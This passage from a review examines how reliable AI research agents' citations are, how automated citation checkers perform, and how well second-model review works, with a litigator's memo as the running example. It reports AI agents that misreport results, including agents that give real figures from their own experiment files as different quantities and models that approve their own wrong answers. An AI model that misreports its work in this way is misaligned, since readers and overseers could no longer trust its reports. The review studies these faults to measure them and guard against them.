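Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, an agent could make. The share of GPT-5.4's cited claims that had support fell from 79% with two calls to 46% with ten and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell less, from 80% to 58%. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout.

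They attribute this to the models losing track of which fact came from which source as the amount of material grows. An alternative explanation is that an agent with more material makes more specific claims, which are harder to support. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. In either case, a user who asks for more thorough research may get a report with more claims to check and more checking needed for each one.

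### Where the mistakes come from

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced the mistakes in three open-source systems to the models responsible. In these systems, searchers summarize pages or copy out extracts, researchers turn those into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. One of the systems, MS-Agent, also has a reporter that writes the chapters.

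For each faulty sentence in a report, a judge model searched everything the orchestrator had received for passages that supported the sentence. If the passages didn't fully support it, the orchestrator had hallucinated, meaning it had added something its material did not contain. If they did fully support it, the judge checked whether the passages had citations and whether the orchestrator had carried them over. When the orchestrator had done nothing wrong, the procedure repeated the test on whichever model had written the passage.

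| System | Citation recall | Where the errors in the final report began | Hallucinations among those errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | Orchestrator 85%, researcher 15% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | Orchestrator 53%, reporter 47% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | Orchestrator 100% | 95% |

TrajectoryKit, which runs entirely on a small model, often cited real sources for invented statistics, but its reports scored about as well for quality as MS-Agent's. Most errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were in the citations. The orchestrator had material that supported the sentence, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the material had reached the orchestrator without one. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which readers cannot open.

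Many of the errors seem to arise when documents are combined. Only 4% of the extracts that AI-Q's searcher copied from single pages had a problem, although a word-for-word extract can go wrong only by losing its context. When the same searcher summarized several pages together, 62% of its sentences had a mistake, and the rate for the researcher's notes was 71%. MS-Agent's searcher, which summarized one page at a time, had an error rate under 1%. These rates are approximate because they come from about 100 to 200 items per component, and the judge's labels exactly matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

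Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tested two simple repairs to AI-Q in separate runs. One gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes, and the other added an instruction not to use uncited information. On 50 questions, each change raised citation recall from about 65% to 70% without lowering the quality of the reports. The standard errors are around four points, so the true gain may be smaller. Precision rose from 88% to 94% with the extracts and to 91% with the instruction.

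Even after the repairs, AI-Q's precision was more than 20 points above its recall, a gap about as wide as Liu, Zhang and Liang found in 2023. Both of AI-Q's figures are higher than theirs, but the questions and judges were different. Because of this gap, a reader who samples a report's citations and finds them sound will tend to overestimate how many of its claims have support.

### Facts that a report should contain

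Support tests check only the claims a report makes, so omissions don't lower its score. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, starts from what a good report should contain. Its 100 tasks were adapted from requests by Perplexity users, with preference given to those where the original answer had disappointed the user. Specialists, including lawyers and doctors, wrote about 39 criteria per task, and a judge model marked each as met or unmet.

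The best system in the original study, Perplexity's agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68% for factual accuracy, 65% for citation quality and 90% for presentation. Every system tested scored highest on presentation, so judging reliability by polish can mislead readers.

Both of the lower scores are easy to misread. "Citation quality" measures whether the report cites the primary documents that the specialists expected, not whether those documents support its sentences. "Factual accuracy" mostly measures whether the report states the facts on the specialists' list. Each task has about 20 criteria that reward a correct fact and, on average, fewer than one that penalizes a false statement. A report could therefore include all the expected facts, add several false statements and still score well. The 68% means that about a third of the expected facts, weighted by importance, were missing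 or wrong. The litigator cannot find the missing facts by following citations.

Newer models score higher on Steel.dev's leaderboard page, *DRACO* (2026), which lists overall scores of 77.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, 80.4% for Opus 4.8 and 86.4% for Claude Mythos 5, all with the same judge model. This is real progress in writing research reports, but the absolute scores are much less certain than the trend, because Opus 4.8 scored only 58.8% in another company's test with a different judge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also warns against comparing its DRACO results with the original ones, since the original judge is no longer available and the choice of judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points. The overall scores also combine all the categories, so they don't show how much of the improvement was in accuracy.

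### Law and medicine

Companies selling legal research tools have presented grounding as a remedy for invented cases. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which draw on the companies' own databases. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it, and found that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more often, so grounding helped, but the tools were much less reliable than advertised.

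Kevin Wu and colleagues reported similar results in 2025 using SourceCheckup, a system they built to test medical answers. The cited sources failed to support about 30% of the individual statements that GPT-4o made with web search, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

These models and tools are now old. The newer DRACO results look much better. Perplexity's agent scored 90% on law, its best field, and 81% on medicine, while Claude Opus 4.6 with ordinary search tools scored 89% on law. But these are overall scores for general research agents, and they include presentation and depth of analysis. Each field's score also rests on few questions, because the 100 tasks are spread over ten fields. The results suggest that a current agent will give the litigator most of what a specialist would look for. They don't measure how often she would be unable to rely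 on its citations, or show how far the rates that Magesh and colleagues found for the commercial legal tools have fallen.

An average also hides how serious the errors are. The DRACO rubrics deduct up to 500 points for a dangerous medical recommendation but award at most 20 for a correct fact, because one wrong dose can do harm that no number of accurate sentences makes up for. Medical sources can also be harder to reach. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that 17% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare questions did not work, compared with 4% in mathematics.

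*VeriTrace* (2026) presents a research agent that scores the quality of its sources and records where they disagree. The paper still advises people to check the output before using it in medicine, law or finance, because the design cannot fully prevent citations from drifting from their sources.

### What the litigator still has to read

A citation identifies the opinion the litigator needs to check, but it doesn't guarantee that the opinion supports the claim. If her memo's forty citations were as reliable as those of Claude Opus 4.5 in the test by Onweller and colleagues, about nine would fail to support their claims. At GPT-5.4's rate, about 21 would. Nearly all forty links would lead to a working page on the right subject, so she couldn't quickly tell which ones to read closely. Grounding would save her from searching for each source, but on its own it would not reduce the review burden.

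The remaining reading can be slow. The annotators who tested the method of Hirsch and colleagues took about ten minutes per sentence, even with the relevant material in front of them. They were graduate students paid $35 an hour, so each judgment cost nearly $6. Their task was harder than just checking whether the material supported a sentence, because they also had to identify the kind of mistake the system had made. At the same pace, checking the litigator's forty citations would take six hours and forty minutes.

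Claims with missing or incomplete citations take even longer to check. At AI-Q's original rates, about 41 of every 100 claims that needed a citation were not adequately supported by the citations they had. Roughly 13 of these were hallucinations. For the other 28 or so, the system had material that backed the claim but didn't cite it fully. Readers would have to search for evidence that might already be in the system's logs, so these errors are a good target for developers even though the claims may be true.

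Even when a passage supports the claim, someone may still have to check whether the source is reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, found no benchmark that audits every step from claim to citation to passage to source reliability. The closest it describes is ReportBench, which compares cited statements with their sources and checks uncited ones against the web. For the litigator, checking reliability includes checking whether the source is still good law.

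## Tests of automated citation checking

Checking a citation means finding out whether the source exists, whether its details are cited correctly, and whether it supports the claim. Each of these is harder to automate than the one before.

### One citation, step by step

Turner (2026), in *Agent Skill*, describes a checker that runs in Claude or ChatGPT and goes through every citation in a manuscript. It found a mistake in Turner's own draft. A sentence about agreeing with a collaborator on contributions and publication plans cited a 2009 article by Vicens and Bourne. That article is about combining teaching and research. Turner had meant to cite their 2007 article on successful collaboration. The checker works roughly like this:

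1. It extracts the sentence and the reference attached to it, and confirms that the citations in the text match the reference list.
2. It looks up the reference in databases such as Crossref and PubMed, and compares the title, authors, journal, date and identifier. The 2009 article is real, so it passes.
3. It fetches the full text from an open-access collection or a folder of PDFs.
4. It finds the passages that bear on the claim.
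5. It judges whether they support the claim, looking for problems such as overstatement, a different study population, a wrong figure or a causal claim drawn from a correlation. The 2009 article fails here because it covers the wrong subject.
6. It reports the problems in order of importance and suggests fixes.

A tool that stopped after the second step would have missed the mistake. The checker also reported five minor issues, including claims somewhat stronger than their sources. However, a test on one draft doesn't show how often the tool is wrong.

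### How often models still invent references

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. A program then compared each title with those in four indexes, using the score

similarity = 2 × matching characters ÷ total characters in both titles

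A person reviewed every candidate that scored 0.90 or more to exclude different papers with similar titles. If no index contained the title, the researchers counted the reference as invented.

By this measure, 55% of about 24,500 answers were invented. The rate for individual models ranged from 10% to 98%. The five models released in 2026 invented 35% of their references and got every detail right in only 32%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate partly because it declined to answer more than half the time, which left readers with no false reference to look up in those cases. When it did answer, 21% of its references were invented.

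Many citations of real papers had wrong details. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the journal and year were nearly always right, but the author list was right only 52% of the time. Models typically got the first author right and made up the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both named real papers in about 77% of their answers. A checker that only searched for titles would therefore have rated them as equal, but Opus got the author list right for 79% of those papers and Sonnet for 29%.

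This test was hard because the models had to recall a complete reference from memory, and 50 of the 69 passages had been published with an invented reference, so a suitable paper may not always have existed. Models do much better when they can choose from real records. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models picked references from a list of papers in the prompt, and at most 1.2% of any model's first-round citations matched nothing on the list.

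Research agents with search tools also invent few papers, but wrong details remain common in AI-generated references. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references from mid-2025 AI systems and found that 3% were invented, while 64% had at least one wrong detail. ChatGPT's Deep Research invented none, and 78% of its references were perfect.

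The newest model that Topaz and colleagues tested came out in May 2026. Developers have released stronger models since, so the rates are probably lower now. Invented references still get into the literature. Yin (2026) estimates in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that papers from 2025 contain about 147,000 of them.

### Invented links and automatic correction

AI answers often cite web pages instead of full references. Rao and colleagues tested the links from ten chatbots and research agents with web search, and found that 5% to 18% did not work. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it, which was the case for 3% to 13% of all links. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may once have existed.

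Google's research agent invented 13% of its links and OpenAI's invented 3.5%. Although 10% of OpenAI's links were dead, most of those had once worked, so a reader could look for an archived copy. An invented link never led to a page, so a reader who wants to confirm the claim has to search for a source from scratch.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a short program that tests links, let the models replace any links that failed, and compared the results on 435 questions.

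| Model | Dead links before | Dead links after | Links the program could not settle | Unsettled links per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% | 3.7 |

The correction clearly helped, but the final rates look too low. The paper also lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented, which is hard to reconcile with only 0.6% being dead. The program could not tell whether links were dead if they timed out or were behind paywalls or blocks on automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, including all such links would add about two percentage points to the final figures for GPT-5.1 and Claude, and about one to Gemini's.

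A person who wanted to be sure would have to open one to four links per answer. That takes a few minutes, which saves time compared with testing all of them. Weaker models benefit less. GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the program had already rejected, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links did not work.

### False alarms about real sources

Tools that check whether cited works exist catch most bad references, but they also flag many good ones. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five free tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. Manual checks had shown that 71 of the references were sound and 33 were invented or otherwise faulty.

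| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Share of the list flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 65% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 63% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 55% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 74% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 37% |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference, but a person would still have to look up 68 of the 104, which saves about a third of the work. HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than bad ones, so its flags were useless in this test. HalluCiteChecker left the fewest references to look up, but it missed nearly half of the bad ones.

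Almost a third of these references were bad, so a flag was more likely to be correct than it would be in most documents. If only five of 100 references were bad, RefChecker would flag about 53, and 48 of those would be false alarms.

Badalova and Mayr trace the mistakes to errors in extracting references from PDFs, incomplete records and gaps in the databases. A real government report or book chapter can be missing from every index a tool searches. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from one document. HalRef is also built for the layout of computational linguistics papers and may do better on those.

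*Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) notes that several commercial checkers return only "real" or "fake", without naming the detail that is wrong. The user then can't tell whether a flagged citation lists an author by a nickname or refers to an invented paper. *Source or It Didn't Happen* argues for a middle category that would cover such name variants as well as non-academic sources.

When invented references are rare, most of the work goes into ruling out suspicious ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed by hand that 30 of them, about one in 15, were invented. It confirmed only clear cases, so some of the others may have been invented too.

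An AI agent that searches several databases may raise fewer false alarms. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (Janse van Rensburg, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of the 1,212 references it checked in 24 published papers. It also checked the 916 references in a doctoral thesis in 90 minutes, about six seconds each.

Despite the low false-alarm rate, the agent left people many references to check. It verified about 92% of the references in the published papers, leaving around 100. The specific errors it found account for at most 30 of those. Someone would have to look up the other 70 or so, whether or not they count as false alarms. Some were probably to non-English works or to reports that the databases don't cover. People also checked only a sample of the agent's verdicts, so the study doesn't show how many bad references the agent passed.

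Test cases can also make a checker look more accurate than it is. Rao and colleagues cite results for CiteAudit, a tool that was 97% accurate on generated examples but 90% accurate on real ones.

### Checkers for court citations

The existence of a cited source is easier to check in American law, where a citation normally gives the volume, reporter and page of a published decision. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the tools of the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records. A free web page looks up one citation at a time. Developers can also submit a whole brief to a service that checks its citations against more than 18 million in the project's database and flags any it can't find. The litigator would then have a short list of flagged citations to look up instead of all forty.

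Hicks says the lookup only checks whether a case exists. Finding out whether the case supports the point it is cited for still takes "a careful read". Lawyers also need a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned or weakened a decision. Commercial citators require a subscription, and the Free Law Project is testing a free one.

Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a more ambitious checker, the Mellea Legal Requirements Checker, which extracts the case citations from a document, confirms that each case is real, and judges whether it supports the text. The team tried it on 26 court filings that contained false citations, and it took about eight minutes per document. That is far less than a day of reading, but the announcement gives no accuracy figures. The litigator can't safely use the tool to decide which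 opinions to skip until she knows how often it approves a case that doesn't support the text.

### Whether the source supports the claim

In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAFE, an early system that uses a model to split long answers into separate facts and check each one with Google searches. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. SAFE cost about 19 cents per answer, compared with $4 for the annotators. But the annotators were crowdworkers, and a specialist might also have corrected them. SAFE compared facts with whatever its searches found, so it didn't test whether a particular source supported a particular sentence.

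He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, built a checker for that job. They argue that earlier systems often fail because the sentence that cites a source makes a poor search query. It may include the author's own additions, describe the finding from a different point of view, or run several claims together. In their system, GPT-5 mini first rewrites the sentence in three steps:

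- It keeps only the part that the citation is meant to support.
- It rephrases that part so that it begins with "The study".
- It joins the separate claims with "and", so that later steps don't overlook one.

The same model then reads the full source and selects up to ten relevant sentences. A program matches these to the original text, in case the model has altered them. Finally, a classifier labels the citation as accurate or as a minor or major error. A minor error is a claim that has some basis in the source but goes beyond it, for example by overgeneralizing. Major errors include wrong figures, contradictions and sources that don't discuss the claim.

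The researchers tested 18 classifiers on 144 citations from library and information science that experts had labeled. For each label, they calculated

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For each label, precision is the share of the citations given that label which deserved it, and recall is the share of the citations deserving it which received it. The overall score is the average of the three labels' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, so the rarer errors count as much as the accurate citations. A perfect checker would score 1.

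The best automated versions scored 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the best version without rewriting. When people rewrote the claims and chose the evidence, the best score rose only to 0.75. Better searching would close only part of the gap, because the models also misjudge evidence chosen by a human expert. The 0.69 may be slightly too high, since the researchers chose the best setup for each classifier by its score on the same 144 citations.

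Automated checking costs 1.1 to 1.2 cents per citation, mostly for reading the source, or $110 to $122 for 10,000 citations. Checking the litigator's forty citations would cost less than 50 cents. Hirsch and colleagues' human annotators cost nearly $6 per sentence on a somewhat harder task. For an individual user, accuracy limits the use of automated checking much more than price does.

He and colleagues recommend the system as a screening tool, with experts prioritizing "major error" flags and papers that have several of them. That is sensible advice for a journal that would otherwise check almost nothing. It helps the litigator less, because she is responsible for every citation and the score is too low to justify skipping the ones that pass. The score also doesn't give her the miss and false-alarm rates, which determine how much she has to review.

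False alarms about support take longer to clear than false alarms about existence, since somebody has to read the source. They have several causes:

- **Paywalls.** In the larger of the two sets of links that Rao and colleagues tested, between 7% and 17% blocked their program, mostly at academic publishers. A checker that sees only the abstract may flag a claim that the full paper supports.
- **Conversion errors.** Turning a PDF into plain text can separate a figure from the heading that explains it.
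- **Partial support.** A claim may be a little stronger than its source, and reasonable people disagree about how much that matters. The experts who labeled citations for He and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A flag that a source only partly supports a sentence is often useful, but handling it can take as long as checking the citation without a tool. The reader must find the passage, decide whether the sentence overstates it and perhaps rewrite the sentence.

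### Real numbers attached to the wrong thing

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond fabrication* why a program can't verify a number just by finding the same figure in the source. They examined papers in which AI agents reported their own experiments, and compared the numbers with the result files the agents had saved.

The researchers labeled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. After they excluded settings and extraction errors, 211 reported results remained, and 53 of these lacked support. Of those 53, 47 did appear in the agent's files, but as the value of something else. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another reported the baseline's score as that of its new method. A third reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only match in the files was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the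 researchers estimated that about 81% of unsupported numbers were real values reported as something else.

A program that accepted any number found somewhere in the files would have passed between 87% and 95% of the unsupported ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around each matching value in the files:

score = shared words ÷ (√words in either place × √words around the number in the paper)

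The score is high when the paper and the file describe the same quantity. The checker then repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers, which for 0.4583 range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the original number only if that number scores above a fixed threshold and higher than all ten alternatives. If a wrong number scored equally well, that would suggest the original match was a coincidence.

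Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 (92%) were right. But it certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a paper, so somebody still has to trace more than three-quarters of them. They can't treat a missing certificate as a sign of error, because in a separate set of papers that the researchers had held back for testing, 57% of the uncertified numbers were traceable to the correct result. The share left to trace depends heavily on which model wrote the paper. The checker certified 76% of the numbers in papers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but only 8% to 17% for seven of the other eight agents.

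The researchers also gave the evidence to Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, many more than the checker did, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with the checker's seven. Of 129 numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, Claude and the checker both accepted 52, and 51 of those were right. A person could reasonably skip the numbers that both accept, but these would be less than a quarter of the numbers in a typical paper.

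The same mistake can occur in any report that draws on tables. An analyst's AI might give last year's revenue as this year's, or one region's sales as the national total. Because the figure would be on the cited page, a hurried reader could miss the error as easily as a program would.

### Errors that pass every check

A source can exist, be cited with the right details and support the claim, and still be wrong. He et al. mention a short letter from 1980 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which many later papers cited as evidence that opioids carry a low risk of addiction. The letter concerned hospital patients. A good checker that read the letter might flag a paper that applied its finding to everyone. But if an AI report cited one of those later papers, the check would pass, because that paper does make the claim.

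Citations to retracted articles and overturned decisions can also pass, unless the checker looks up their current status. Likewise, a certificate from Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker shows that a number matches the recorded result, but the experiment behind it could still have been badly designed.

These checks also miss omissions, such as leaving out decisions that go against the litigator's client. Hicks points to tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points that the client didn't need to give up. A brief with these faults can still cite real cases accurately throughout, and according to Hicks, it takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case to notice them.

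## Tests of review by a second model

A second model can look for faults that citation checks miss, but its objections are judgments, so somebody still has to decide which of them are right.

### From rereading to debate

In the simplest form of review, the user asks the model that wrote a text to look for mistakes in it in the same conversation. The model still has its earlier reasoning in context and may repeat it. The user can instead paste only the finished text into a new session, or give it to a different model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also distinguishes between reviewers from the same family as the writing model, as with a larger and a smaller version of Llama, and reviewers from other families. In each case the reviewer returns a list of objections, and a person or the writing model decides what to change.

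Debate adds a judge, who can be a person or a model weaker than the debaters. In the form Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models defend opposite answers, and a judge who may know less than either picks one. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In proposer-critic debate, one model gives an answer, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and the judge decides whether the answer is right. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the model that gave the answer.

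### When checking is easier than producing

Solving an equation may take several steps, but checking a proposed solution only takes substituting it back in. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), even the model that wrote a text can have advantages when checking it, because it can focus entirely on one claim, look up a source it had not opened, compare drafts that disagree, and follow a list of checks drawn from earlier failures.

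The tax problems described earlier, from *Solving versus Verifying*, show how much a check depends on what the model is asked. The test included 108 cases with a planted contradiction, such as a couple filing both jointly and separately in the same year. When asked to solve these cases, the four most accurate models gave the answer to the original, uncontradicted case 63% to 76% of the time. When asked whether the facts were consistent, they reported 75% to 83% of the contradictions and raised a false alarm on at most 5.5% of the sound cases. Solving each case three times and looking for disagreement would have caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions, so most of the gain came from asking a different question.

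The same check was much less useful for finding missing facts, which are a vaguer fault. Across all six models tested, the checker reported missing facts in 80% of the sound cases, because a strict reader can nearly always ask for another detail about a taxpayer. The four best models caught at least 95% of the conflicts over filing status, but only 30% to 59% of those over dependents. Some of the conflicts over dependents were debatable, since a child doesn't always count as a dependent in tax law.

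Checking an answer is no easier than producing it when both require the same work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a new session. The models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. To check an answer, they had to find the same feature in the same image, and they tended to misread it again. Hiding the first answer and having the models solve the problem from scratch didn't help much, since they made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time.

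A narrower test did better. The model identified a visible feature that would distinguish its answer from a rival, then checked for that feature without seeing either answer before choosing between them. In a first trial, this overturned 24% of the wrong answers the model had accepted and 12% of the right ones. Similarly, the litigator might learn more by asking whether a court enforced the clause than by asking whether her memo is correct.

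All six models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. The odds were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high, although nobody told the models who had written each answer. A simpler explanation than favoritism is that the model misreads the image in the same way both times. When Jin and colleagues fed the verdicts back to the models over five rounds, at most 6% of the answers that started wrong ended up right, and most were still wrong at the end but had been approved.

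Having a model review its work in a new session may not change much either. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and plant five errors in each. Claude found 28% of the errors when it reviewed its work in the original conversation and 27% in a new session. A second pass in the original conversation found 23%, and a smaller share of its objections matched a planted error. Song could not check the records of these same-model reviews against the raw output, so the exact rates are uncertain.

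### One flaw in a research design

Unlike a contradiction, a flaw in a research design is visible only to someone who understands what the experiment is supposed to show. For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) wrote up experiments from leading machine-learning papers as proposals of about 1,000 words. They then changed around 2% of the text to introduce a serious flaw, such as tuning one method more carefully than its competitor. A model had to pick the sounder of the two versions. It compared each of the 1,858 pairs twice, once in each order, and scored only if it was right both times.

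Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, where guessing would score 25%. The older Opus 4.6 scored 43%. It was right in 66% of individual comparisons, but its choice often depended on which version came first.

A reviewer of a real draft has no sound version of it for comparison. When the models rated each proposal separately, Opus 5 rated the sound version higher 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All the models scored lower on this task than on direct comparison, by 4 to 19 percentage points.

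The benchmark probably overstates how often models miss clear flaws. Its designers removed pairs that models found easy. From reviews by people with graduate training in the field, they estimate that 14% of the remaining pairs are invalid. Of the reviewed pairs that all three leading models got wrong, about a third were invalid. For most of the rejected pairs, the reviewers agreed that the method had changed but not that it had become clearly worse.

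The models often identified the flaw but then excused it, either by treating it as standard practice or by giving the design credit for being specific. One model identified that a proposal leaked information to the method under test, but preferred it because it disclosed the leak. The verdict alone would have misled a reader. Reading the reasoning might have revealed the flaw, but that saves less time than relying on a trustworthy verdict.

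### Finding mistakes in papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to review 2,500 published AI papers. One pass looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or figures that disagreed with the text, and a second tried to discard false reports. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, most of them minor. The researchers checked 316 reports from 60 papers and confirmed 263. To estimate how many mistakes the checker missed, they planted 90 in copies of five of their own papers.

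Two later studies also planted errors in real papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) put 357 errors into 30 recent papers and tested twelve systems, including their own, Skepthical. Skepthical uses models from three companies, fetches the cited papers and runs code to check calculations. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers.

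| Test | Best system | Planted errors caught | Flags judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues, AI papers | GPT-5 checker | 60% | 17% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Skepthical | 71% | 3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 81% | 13% |
| Litvak, psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% | Not measured |

These are the best results, and other systems did far worse. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. Two small models trained on past reviews caught less than 3% of the errors in either field. Developers have since released stronger models, which probably catch more errors.

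Bianchi and colleagues built a checker that gives a person few reports to review. In the papers they examined by hand, it made about five reports per paper, fewer than one of which was false. But if it finds 60% of real mistakes, as it did of planted ones, it would miss two or three in an average paper. The reader also can't safely skip the reports that the checker labels minor. People considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes potentially substantive, but the checker had given only 62 of them the same label.

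Other reviewers produce much more to read. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten psychology papers, or about 51 per paper, to catch seven planted errors in each. Some of the other comments were presumably useful, since the original papers had their own faults, but Litvak did not check them. At five minutes a comment, a person would need more than four hours to go through all the comments on one paper.

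The seven of Litvak's errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure, which help a reader judge whether the researchers selected their results. A careful referee would have asked about the missing statements, but none of the systems flagged them.

AI reviewers can still catch slips that are easy to miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One AI review pointed out that a paper listed numbers in the wrong order, which produced a physiologically impossible value.

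Faulty reasoning seems harder to find than a wrong number. In 2025 Nils Dycke and Iryna Gurevych inserted faulty research logic into papers and found that automatic reviewers failed to detect it. Those systems are now old. The newer tests show large gains on errors confined to one place in a paper, but they don't measure how well models judge an argument that runs through the whole paper.

### False criticisms

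A reviewer model's false alarms can take longer to settle than a citation checker's, because the reader has to follow the objection before rejecting it. A reader who can't do the mathematics can't settle a mathematical objection, and these were the least reliable kind in the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues. On papers without planted errors, 30% of the leading systems' mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were clearly false, compared with 3% of general objections.

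Some false criticisms come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. When Song gave Claude's texts to models from other companies, 187 of their 1,995 unmatched objections came from such gaps. Most were false claims that a feature or tool didn't exist. A reviewer model could make the same mistake about a court decision issued after its training ended.

The severity labels were little help in deciding what to read first. The models from other companies labeled 70% of their correct objections major or critical, but also 55% of those that matched no planted fault. A few of these may have been right, because Song's scoring counted any other fault as a false alarm.

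Invented sources seem to be a smaller problem in reviews than in other AI text. The AI conference AAAI used an AI system to review papers submitted for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that an automated tool matched 1,346 citations in 100 of these reviews to published work. One citation that the tool flagged as fake was a real paper listed with the wrong venue.

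### Shared mistakes

A second model helps only if it sometimes catches errors the first one missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

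When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they were more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. Based on the regression for the first set, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. Part of this increase may come from the questions, because good models mostly miss hard questions with one tempting wrong option, and a few where the answer key is wrong.

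Shared errors also distort the verdicts of models used as judges. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. They underrated stronger models because they marked down correct answers to questions they would have got wrong.

Later studies found similar overlap in professional tasks:

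- **Law.** In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.
- **Forecasting.** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

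Kohli estimates that the nine-judge panel mentioned earlier provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

Review by a second model may work less well on open-ended work. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often all of its 67 models failed on the same question. This almost never happened when hard science questions came with answer options, but it did happen when the models had to write their own answers to the same questions. Correlations between pairs of models understated how often the whole group failed, by a factor of at least 2.5.

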